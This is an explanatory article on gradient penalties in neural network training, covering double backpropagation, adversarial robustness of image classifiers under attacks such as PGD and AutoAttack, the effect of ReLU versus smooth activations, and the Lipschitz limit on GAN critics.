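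The encoder's Jacobian turned out to be useful in itself. In *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012) examine its leading singular vectors, the directions of input change that affect the representation most. Near a given example, these are the directions in which the input can plausibly vary and still resemble the training data, and their singular values indicate by how much. Tangent propagation needs a designer to supply such directions, but a contractive autoencoder finds them from unlabelled examples, which Simard and colleagues had said in 1998 would be necessary for speech.

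### Which explanation fits best

Neural networks also went out of fashion. According to Simard and colleagues, the organizers of the NIPS conference found in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This must have left fewer people to try either method. But it doesn't explain why researchers who kept working on neural networks, including LeCun and Simard, chose other techniques.

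The evidence best supports the explanation that substitutes worked well enough and needed less computation. Data augmentation took the place of tangent propagation. One of the method's inventors recommended distorted images and listed tangent propagation as unnecessary, and the distortions gave excellent results without second derivatives. Noise was the substitute for general gradient penalties, and it matched the Jacobian penalty almost exactly in the 2011 tests. The explanation has weaker support for double backpropagation, because noise penalizes a different gradient and none of these experiments compared noise with double backpropagation.

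The difficulty of programming second derivatives probably also discouraged people from using these methods, mostly because the extra work brought little gain in accuracy. The popularity of the contractive autoencoder supports this view, since its penalty had a short formula and gave better results than adding noise.

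## Did the revival after 2017 make classifiers more accurate or more robust?

Most of the groups that reinvented the old penalties were looking for a defence against adversarial examples. In 2014, according to Varga and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio penalized the Jacobian of each layer separately, which takes less computation than penalizing the Jacobian of the whole network. In 2015, Lyu, Huang and Liang discussed how gradient penalties relate to training on adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the 2015 paper did not compare the two in an experiment. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles arrived at the formula for double backpropagation in 2017 and called it DataGrad. Their program avoided second derivatives by finding an adversarial example for each training image and penalizing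 the change in loss between the two. This made their classifiers more robust, but they did not report whether it also improved accuracy.

One objection to all these penalties is that they act directly only at the training images, so a network could satisfy them by being flat very close to each image and changing abruptly in between. Varga and colleagues raise this objection against their own method. Finlay and Oberman trace the version about attacks to a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner expanded on in 2018. In a network with ReLU activations, the loss can rise steeply a very short distance from a point where its gradient is small.

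Varga and colleagues tested the objection by training a network on 100 noisy samples of sin 5x, with x between −1 and 1, and penalizing the slope only at those samples. The fitted curve became smoother everywhere, and with the best λ its mean squared error fell from 0.000166 to 0.000016. To check that the network could produce flat steps, they added a second point 0.001 away from each sample, with the same target, and the network fitted those points too. They conclude that the pathological solutions exist but that training doesn't find them.

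The curve is an easy case because its samples are only about 0.02 apart on average. Images are much further apart, so the objection is stronger for them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the average size of the input gradient fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that the difference grew with the number of pixels.

### Accuracy with few and with many training images

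Varga and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary images, as Drucker and Le Cun had in 1991. They compared double backpropagation with their own penalty on a random sum of the logits. For digits, they used a modern version of LeNet-5, with and without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used a residual network with about 2.5 million weights. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 test images.

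| Training images | No gradient penalty | Random sum of logits | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MNIST digits, no dropout | 96.99% | 97.59% | 97.56% |
| 2,000 MNIST digits, dropout | 97.29% | 97.65% | 97.98% |
| 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.63% | 59.24% | 57.45% |
| All 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with augmentation | 93.71% | 93.74% | 94.14% |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs, each with a different random selection of training images. On digits with dropout, double backpropagation removed about a quarter of the errors, a gain several times larger than the variation between runs. On 2,000 photographs, results varied by about two percentage points from run to run. The 3.6-point gain from the random sum is still convincing, but the 1.8-point gain from double backpropagation is less certain.

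The last row is weaker evidence because it shows the best result from seven values of λ, each run once. Double backpropagation beat the unpenalized network at six of the seven values, which suggests a small real gain, though all six comparisons use the same unpenalized run. The random sum beat the unpenalized network at only one value, by 0.03 points. On MNIST too, the benefit of double backpropagation shrank as the training set grew, although it was still visible with 20,000 images.

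The gains are largest with little data because many functions can fit a small training set, and the penalty favours the flatter ones. More images and augmentation both give each image closer neighbours with the same label, and fitting them all already prevents most unnecessary changes in the function's output between them.

Penalties on the full Jacobian gave similar gains. Sokolić and colleagues had penalized the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities in 2017. When Varga and colleagues tried this on 2,000 digits, they got an accuracy of 97.63%, compared with about 97.4% for similar networks without a gradient penalty. Penalizing the full Jacobian of the logits gave 97.76%. The random sum, which estimates that penalty with less computation, was no less accurate, at 97.79%. Among the three penalties, only the difference between the random sum and the penalty on probabilities was statistically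 significant.

Double backpropagation was harder to tune. The best λ was 50 for 2,000 digits, 1 for 2,000 photographs and 0.01 for the full CIFAR-10 training set. Varga and colleagues suspect that this is because λ has to make the penalty vanish neither too quickly nor too slowly as the network fits its training images. They also found that without weight decay, a larger λ led to smaller weights, in line with the finding from 1992, but with weight decay it led to larger weights, up to the point where accuracy collapsed.

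### The first claims of robustness

Ross and Doshi-Velez used double backpropagation with cross-entropy as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy under attack on validation images, as long as the network stayed at least 97% as accurate on normal ones.

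They used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), described at the start, moves every pixel by the same amount. A targeted version of FGSM moves the pixels towards a wrong answer chosen in advance. The third, JSMA, changes only the few pixels that most raise the probability of the chosen wrong answer. For comparison, they also used adversarial training, which trains the network on new adversarial examples made at each step by attacking the current model. They made these examples with FGSM, using a step of 0.3.

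Most of the evidence for the penalty comes from transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for one network and uses them on another. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against FGSM steps of up to 0.3, the size used in training, but the penalty generally did better against larger steps. Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training". But they write that networks with the penalty seem vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. Adversarial examples made for these networks also fooled all the others. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against white-box attacks.

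These attacks now look weak, and so does the adversarial training. FGSM takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step without becoming robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later saw this happen when they trained a large network on FGSM examples. At one point in training, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under an attack with 100 small steps. Outperforming a network trained on FGSM examples is therefore not strong evidence of robustness.

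Ross and Doshi-Velez got a more lasting result from a study with 11 people. They showed the participants adversarial examples that had fooled different networks and asked which answers seemed most plausible.

| Network | Digits: people chose the network's wrong answer | Digits: people found the mistake reasonable | House numbers: people chose the wrong answer | House numbers: people found the mistake reasonable |
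|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| With a gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

An attack often had to make the image look like a different digit to fool a network trained with the penalty. The differences in how reasonable the mistakes seemed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study used a variant of the penalty that doesn't depend on the label, and it didn't include networks with adversarial training.

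### Gradients that hide a weakness

Small gradients can stop an attack without making the network any safer. This problem, called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, arises when an adversarial example lies nearby but the gradient doesn't help an attacker find it.

The one-input classifier from the section on double backpropagation shows how this happens. The logit for the right class exceeds the other by kx, so the answer changes when x falls below zero, whatever the value of k. At x = 1 and k = 1, the input gradient of the loss is about −0.27, so an attacker can raise the loss by lowering x. At k = 200, the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The classifier is no more robust than it was at k = 1, because lowering x by slightly more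 than 1 still changes its answer.

Defensive distillation, another defence in Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison, made networks appear robust to FGSM, but adversarial examples made for other networks fooled them easily. The method divides the logits by a constant, 50 in their case, during training but not when the network is in use. The logits are then 50 times as large as the ones that training adjusted. The networks appeared robust because FGSM often left the images unchanged.

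A penalty on the loss gradient carries a similar risk, because making the scores steeper can reduce the penalty. Finlay and Oberman write that researchers now view defences based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism". A convincing test therefore needs attacks that don't rely on the gradient at the original image.

### Results against stronger attacks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with adversarial training, which Lyu, Huang and Liang had not done. To a first approximation, a small attack can raise the loss by at most its size times the size of the input gradient, so a gradient penalty should have much the same effect as training on adversarial examples. To test this, they trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various gradient penalties and kinds of adversarial training, each at many strengths. The strongest kind of adversarial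 training used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

At the same accuracy, networks trained with gradient penalties were about as vulnerable as those trained with adversarial training, including PGD training. Penalizing the sum of the gradient's absolute values gave almost the same results as penalizing its ordinary length. But the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The agreement therefore supports the approximation for very small attacks but does not show whether it holds for larger ones.

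The same paper found that training for longer after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but made the networks much more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, in many common kinds of network before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. Enlarging a photograph from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 64 and so should multiply vulnerability by 8. They observed the same square-root growth after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, although strong PGD training reduced and eventually removed it.

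Finlay and Oberman tested larger changes and larger images, using the finite-difference penalty described in the section on cost. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with PGD and three other methods, and used only the result of the most successful attack on each image. One of the other methods needs no gradients, and another searches further from the original image. PGD worked best on most images, but one of the others did better on a significant share.

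The table gives their results as robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
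| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% |

Against attacks of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the stronger penalty came within two points of the best adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman put the difference at about five points for both attack sizes, but at 8/255 the network trained on attacks of that size led by almost 13 points. That network also misclassified nearly twice as many normal images, so the penalty still offered a reasonable compromise between accuracy and robustness.

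On ImageNet, the penalty raised robust top-five accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% against perturbations of 2/255, but gave almost no protection at 8/255. Top-five accuracy is a generous measure, because placing the right class among five guesses is much easier than ranking it first. Finlay and Oberman did not have time to run standard adversarial training on ImageNet, so these figures don't show how the two methods compare there.

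The mixture of attacks makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for these gains. As a further check, Finlay and Oberman estimated an upper limit on the error any attack could cause from the local gradient and how quickly it can change. For the stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, the estimated limit at 2/255 was 20.7%, close to the 18.5% the attacks reached. At 8/255, the attacks reached 58.7%, which exceeded the estimated limit of 55.3%. The estimate is therefore supporting evidence but not a guarantee, as they acknowledge.

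### AutoAttack

Defences are hard to compare when each group chooses its own attacks, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. It includes multi-step gradient attacks, an attack that searches for the nearest point where the network's classification changes, and Square, which tries up to 5,000 altered versions of an image without gradients, using only the network's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails.

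This variety matters for gradient penalties because a penalty may merely make the cross-entropy gradient too small to follow. An attack with a different objective may then still have a usable gradient, and Square doesn't need one. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues presented in 2021, ranks defences by AutoAttack. They report that in a large study, AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations, generally by finding networks to be less robust than their designers had reported. AutoAttack can still miss a weakness, and designers may adapt their defences to it, so *RobustBench* also accepts evaluations with attacks tailored to a particular defence.

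### ImageNet at 4/255

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that a gradient penalty could come close to adversarial training on ImageNet under AutoAttack. They trained Swin-B, the vision transformer from the timing comparison, and penalized the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient, computed only on normal training images. The adversarial training followed one of the best published recipes and used a three-step PGD attack of size 4/255. From here on, accuracy counts only the network's top answer.

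| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the standard test on ImageNet, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and had slightly higher accuracy on normal images. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on normal images by about 1.5 points. Both methods lowered normal accuracy by more than six points compared with ordinary training. A penalty strong enough to make a network resist attacks therefore reduced normal accuracy, while the much weaker penalties used with small training sets improved it.

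Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the transformer's smooth activation functions.

They also checked for gradient masking in several ways. A masked network tends to do worse against adversarial examples made for another network than against attacks on itself, because the other network's gradients are usable. The network with the penalty showed the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of 63.59% against examples made for the adversarially trained network and about 54% when the same 100-step attack targeted it directly. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change grew, as it should when an attack works. Together with AutoAttack, these checks are much stronger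 evidence of robustness than Ross and Doshi-Velez had in 2017.

### Newer results

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured 21 robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Most came from the RobustBench leaderboard as of February 2025. Two are Swin networks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and their accuracies suggest that they are the ones trained with the gradient penalty.

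| Network | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, adversarial training | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L, apparently with a gradient penalty | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| Swin-B, apparently with a gradient penalty | 79.1% | 53.1% |

The adversarially trained Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy of the 21, and the two networks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came eighth and tenth. The two Swin-L networks have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on normal images, but they differ by 6.8 points under attack. With 1,000 images, chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, though the training recipes may differ in other ways too. With much larger networks and web-scale training data, adversarial training has beaten earlier ImageNet records by more than 11 points.

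Reznik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether robust classifiers see categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Seventeen other robust classifiers, including the two by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, and more robust classifiers didn't agree with people more often. This limits what one can infer from the plausible mistakes in Ross and Doshi-Velez's study. A network can be robust near natural images and still have boundaries elsewhere that differ from people's.

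Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction instead of penalizing its size. They trained a Swin network so that the gradient of a likely class's logit was concentrated on the edges in the image. This network reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 51.58% from penalizing the gradient's size and 0% from ordinary training.

*DeepDefense* (2025) proposes a penalty that aligns the loss gradient with the input at every layer. If the gradient points exactly along the input, a tiny change at right angles to the input doesn't alter the loss. In the two-input model from the beginning, the input was (1, 2). If the loss gradient there were (2, 4), a small step along (2, −1) would change the loss at a rate of 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, but a small step along (1, 2) would still raise it. The argument also relies on derivatives at a single point, so it faces the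 same objection as penalties on the gradient's size.

### How the gap grows with the size of the attack

In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training led in robust accuracy by 0.42 points at a perturbation size of 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. With a 100-step attack, the gap kept widening at larger sizes but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255, where both networks had low robust accuracy.

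The gap at small attack sizes may be misleading, because the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that training on weaker attacks might have given better results against weaker attacks. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 figures support this. Against attacks of 2/255, their stronger penalty beat adversarial training that used 8/255 by about four points, but lost to adversarial training that used 2/255 by nearly two.

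Results at 8/255 are less consistent. Finlay and Oberman found a gap of almost 13 points between the penalty and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found one of only 2.45, with 39.60% robust accuracy for the penalty and 42.05% for adversarial training. But the second comparison used a weak baseline. Its adversarially trained network classified only 69.81% of normal images correctly, compared with 77.74% for the network trained with the penalty and 83.7% for Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network.

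We would expect this widening gap from the early objection. On normal ImageNet images, the loss gradients of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' two robust networks had the same average length, 0.31. As an attack moved the image away from the original, the gradient grew faster in the network trained with the penalty than in the adversarially trained one, because the penalty doesn't directly control curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Adversarial training limits this growth better because it trains on images some distance from the originals.

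Penalizing the gradient at attacked images combines the penalty with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried this for one extra pass through the data, starting from the adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49% and accuracy on normal images fell from 77.20% to 76.62%, so the penalty added little to adversarial training against attacks of size 4/255. It is more useful as a substitute for adversarial training when attacks are no larger than about 2/255, where it gives nearly the same protection and can take less computation.

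## Why does the choice of activation function matter so much?

A gradient penalty trains slopes, so it works best when the slopes change gradually as the weights change. They did in the networks of 1991 and 1992, whose units used S-shaped functions such as tanh. Simard and colleagues assumed that the functions they were training were differentiable, "which is generally the case". Most networks of the 2010s used ReLU instead. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its total input rises past zero, and the unit's second derivative, g″, is zero everywhere else. This saves some computation, but it also removes the only term in the penalty's gradient that reflects how a unit's slope depends on its total input.

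### Weights and gates

A ReLU unit works like a gate that either passes its total input on unchanged or blocks it. Let D₁ be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for every open gate in the first hidden layer and a 0 for every closed one, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. For a network with two hidden layers and one linear output with weights w, the directional derivative along v is

r = wᵀD₂W₂D₁W₁v

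Fel and colleagues give this formula for any number of layers. It is tangent propagation's forward pass for v, with every slope equal to 0 or 1. The input and the biases affect r only by determining which gates are open.

One might worry that the weights have no effect either. For a given set of open gates, r doesn't change at all as the input moves, and if the same were true of the weights, training would have nothing to work with. Etmann shows that this isn't so. With the gates fixed, r changes in proportion to any single weight, so the penalty does train the weights. For the first layer, the gradient of ½r² is

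r × (W₁'s backward signal) × vᵀ

where the backward signal is D₁W₂ᵀD₂w. Apart from the factor r, this is an ordinary backpropagation update with v in place of the input.

The biases don't appear in the formula, so a penalty on the slope of a linear output, such as a logit, gives them no gradient. If the penalty applies to an internal layer, the layers below it get no gradient either, as Fel and colleagues point out, because they also affect the slope only through the gates. The penalty in classical double backpropagation does give the biases a gradient, because it contains the output error, which depends directly on them.

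### A network with two units

Take a network with one input, x = 1, and two hidden ReLU units. The first unit has input weight 2, bias 0 and output weight 1. The second has input weight 1, bias −1.1 and output weight 3. Their total inputs are 2 and −0.1, so only the first unit's gate is open. The network's output is 2 and its slope with respect to x is 1 × 2 = 2, so the squared slope is 4.

Raising the second bias to −0.9 brings the second unit's total input to 0.1, which opens its gate. The output rises only to 2.3, but the slope becomes 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and the penalty jumps to 25. The table compares this with the same network built from SiLU units. SiLU multiplies a unit's total input by the logistic function of that input, which gives a smooth curve shaped roughly like ReLU.

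| Activation | Second bias | Output | Slope | Penalty | Penalty's gradient for the second bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| ReLU | −0.9 | 2.3 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| SiLU | −1.1 | 1.62 | 3.53 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| SiLU | −0.9 | 1.92 | 3.83 | 14.7 | 11.4 |

With SiLU, the penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is about 11, which correctly predicts that raising the bias by 0.2 will raise the penalty by about 2.2. With ReLU, the penalty jumps by 21, but its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. The ordinary loss can therefore push the bias across the jump, perhaps to fit a different example, with no opposing gradient from the penalty.

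The weights have a similar problem. While the second unit's gate is closed, the penalty's gradient is zero for both of that unit's weights. As soon as the gate opens, the gradient for the unit's input weight jumps to 30, the largest in the network.

The jump can also make a ReLU network look flatter than it is. With the second bias at −1.1, the slope is 2 at x = 1 but 5 just beyond x = 1.1. A SiLU unit slightly below zero already adds to the slope, so the network's slope at x = 1 partly reflects the steeper region nearby.

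None of this affects ordinary training in the same way. When a gate opens, the unit's output starts from zero, so the network's output and loss change continuously and only their slopes jump.

### Averaging over a batch

Etmann argues that the jumps are less harmful in practice than they look, because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples. Each example's gates flip at different weight values, so the averaged penalty has many small jumps instead of one large one.

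To illustrate this, Etmann trained a small network on 1,500 points of a sine curve between −π and π. The network had two hidden ReLU layers, with eight and five units, and one linear output. Etmann then varied one weight and one bias in the second hidden layer, one at a time, and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. At a single input, about 1.022, the output's slope with respect to the input changed linearly with the weight between jumps. As the bias varied, the slope stayed constant between jumps, so the gradient of the squared slope with respect to the bias was zero. The double backpropagation penalty jumped in the same places, but its gradient with respect to the bias was not zero.

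Etmann then averaged each penalty over 256 random points. The jumps were still visible, but they were small and close together, and the curves looked "almost smooth". Etmann concludes that the jumps affect training much less when it uses batches, and that this explains why gradient penalties had worked in ReLU networks.

The experiment supports the claim that averaging shrinks the jumps. But it used a network that Etmann had trained without a penalty, and it varied only two of the network's parameters, so it doesn't show that training with a strong penalty succeeds.

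Averaging also can't restore a gradient that is missing from every example. Suppose a batch for the two-unit network has 256 inputs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. As the second bias rises from −1.5 to −0.5, the second gate opens for one input after another, and the average penalty climbs from 4 to 25 in steps of about 0.08. The penalty is flat between steps, so backpropagation gives the bias a gradient of zero, even though the curve looks almost smooth and rises by 21 per unit of bias. The weights do get a gradient, but it too leaves out the effect of gates opening and closing.

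### Swapping the activation in a ResNet-50

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect directly on ImageNet. They started with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, already trained in the ordinary way with ReLU. In one copy they replaced every ReLU with SiLU, and in another with GELU, a similar smooth curve common in transformers. The swap reduced accuracy to 0%, so they retrained both copies for three passes through the data and gave the ReLU network the same extra training.

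They then trained each version for 50 more passes, once with the gradient penalty and once with adversarial training with a three-step attack. Throughout, they froze the statistics that the normalization layers use to rescale values, so that only the activation function would differ. The table shows accuracy on normal images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack |
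|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. We would expect this difference if the trouble comes from jumps in the slope, because adversarial training uses only the loss at altered images, and the loss has no jumps. The small gain with adversarial training agrees with work by Xie and colleagues in 2020. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they attributed the gain to better gradients for finding adversarial examples.

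With the penalty, the ReLU network's accuracy on normal images fell sharply during training, while its robust accuracy barely rose. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that gradient descent relies on a small step having roughly the effect calculated from the gradient, which isn't guaranteed when the slopes themselves jump. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how often gates flipped or how wrong the gradients were.

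The comparison is mostly fair. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and swapping the activation function, if anything, put the smooth versions at a disadvantage. The main limitation is that the comparison used only one penalty strength. The penalty was the sum of the gradient's absolute values multiplied by the attack size, and it was added to the ordinary loss with equal weight. To a first approximation, this penalty is the most an attack of 4/255 can add to the loss, so the strength is sensible. But a weaker penalty might still have given the ReLU network some robustness without ruining its accuracy.

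### Earlier networks with ReLU

Weaker gradient penalties had worked with ReLU. All of Finlay and Oberman's main results in 2019 came from ReLU networks, including their gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and their ImageNet experiments with a ResNet-50.

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method may have helped. When a gate flips at a point between the two inputs the method compares, the estimated slope changes gradually as that point moves. In the two-unit network with the second bias at −1.1, the output rises from 2 at x = 1 to 2.7 at x = 1.2, so the estimated slope is 3.5, between the true slopes of 2 and 5. The gradient of the squared estimate with respect to the second bias is 105 instead of zero. Most inputs contribute nothing, but the average gradient over inputs spread evenly as before is 21, which equals the steady rise that ordinary backpropagation missed. Finlay and Oberman used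 a much shorter step, so fewer examples would contribute and each contribution would be larger. They did not test this explanation, and they gave a different reason for preferring finite differences.

Several other things changed between their ImageNet experiment and the one in 2024:

| | Finlay and Oberman | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 with ReLU | Swin-B transformer with smooth activations |
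| Quantity penalized | Squared length of the gradient | Sum of the gradient's absolute values |
| How they trained the penalty | Finite differences | Double backpropagation |
| Training | Code designed for fast training, about 33 hours on four GPUs | 100 passes from a pretrained network, about a week on eight GPUs |

Compared with the squared length of the input gradient, the sum of its absolute values is a better penalty against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Finlay and Oberman used the square of this sum on CIFAR-10 for that reason, but on ImageNet they trained only with the squared length. So their weak result at 8/255 on ImageNet may be partly due to the choice of penalty as well as to ReLU.

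Architecture and training also had a large effect. Swin-B, a transformer trained for longer, had robust accuracy 21 points higher than the ResNet-50 with SiLU when both used the penalty, and almost 23 points higher when both used adversarial training. These changes helped both methods about equally, while the smooth activation closed most of the gap between them. In the ResNet-50, the gap between the methods was almost 25 points with ReLU and less than three with either smooth function.

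A smooth activation was not enough. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that smooth networks also collapsed if the optimizer didn't adapt its step size to each weight, or if the learning rate was too high at the start. The penalty has to shrink the gradient a great deal. In publicly available ResNet-50 networks, the absolute values of the gradient's entries summed to about 3,000 on average after ordinary training and 57 after adversarial training. The researchers therefore used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, and introduced the penalty gradually over the first five passes through the training data. They suggest that the choice of optimizer may be another reason for the earlier failures.

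Earlier researchers may also have chosen weaker penalties on purpose. The Swin-B network with the penalty kept only about 92% of its original accuracy on normal images, so it would not have met Ross and Doshi-Velez's requirement of 97%.

The activation function is a good explanation for why strong penalties failed on ReLU networks, but it only partly explains the weak results before 2024. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, both Finlay and Oberman and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had raised concerns about ReLU, but neither group measured its effect. Repeating the older experiments with only the activation changed would show how much it contributed to their weak results.

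### Smooth activations today

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activation functions the norm in modern architectures. The vision transformers ViT and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. Older networks such as ResNet-101 use ReLU, as do parts of newer ones such as MobileNetV4.

Smooth functions still differ in how sharply they bend. The second derivative peaks at about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. SiLU did slightly better in the ResNet-50 comparison, but the differences in robust accuracy were less than one point. The two functions also differ in other ways, so the peak may not explain SiLU's advantage. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* notes that earlier work had not studied the peak's effect systematically.

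Even with a smooth activation function, the input gradient may not be the best thing to penalize. *DREG* (2026) penalizes each layer's derivatives separately in networks with smooth activations, and reports that this consistently did better than an input gradient penalty. The paper argues that one layer can amplify small changes and a later layer can shrink them, so the input gradient is small even though the values in between are unstable.

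## How did GAN critics come to use the same penalty?

In 2017, while several groups were trying gradient penalties as a defence for classifiers, researchers in Montreal and New York used one to train generative adversarial networks (GANs) to generate images. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced GANs in 2014.

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image. The critic, also called the discriminator, scores both real and generated images. Training adjusts the critic to score real images higher than generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. If this works, the generated images gradually come to resemble the real ones.

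The critic's input gradient matters more than a classifier's because the generator learns from it. Backpropagation computes how each generator weight affects the score by starting at the score, passing back through the critic to the image, and continuing into the generator. All the generator gets from the critic is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which has one number per pixel. The generator barely learns if these numbers are close to zero, and its weights jump around if they are very large or erratic.

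### Why the critic needs a limited slope

In the original GAN, the critic outputs the probability that an image is real. If the critic is optimal at every generator update, the generator minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, use a simple example to show why this can fail. The real data are points along a vertical line, and the generated data lie on a parallel line at a distance θ. Unless θ is zero, the lines don't overlap and the divergence is log 2, whether θ is 0.01 or 100. Its slope with respect to θ is therefore zero, so the generator can't use it to tell which way to move.

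Arjovsky and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead. If the two distributions are heaps of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For the two lines, it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is intractable for images, but a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality provides another route. The Wasserstein distance equals the largest possible value of

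average score of real data − average score of generated data

over all critics with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For such a critic, the scores of two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs. Without this limit, doubling every score would double the difference, and training could increase it forever. In the example of the two lines, the best critic's score falls by 1 for every unit of movement from the real line towards the generated one. Its input gradient has length 1 everywhere, so the generator receives an equally strong signal at any distance.

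### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by clipping the weights. After every update, they set any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer endpoint. This keeps the Lipschitz constant below a value that depends on the network, so the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance multiplied by an unknown constant.

"Wasserstein GAN" calls clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit, but keeps it because it is simple and already worked well. The weights can take a long time to reach the ends of a wide clipping range, while a narrow one can make the gradients vanish in a network with many layers.

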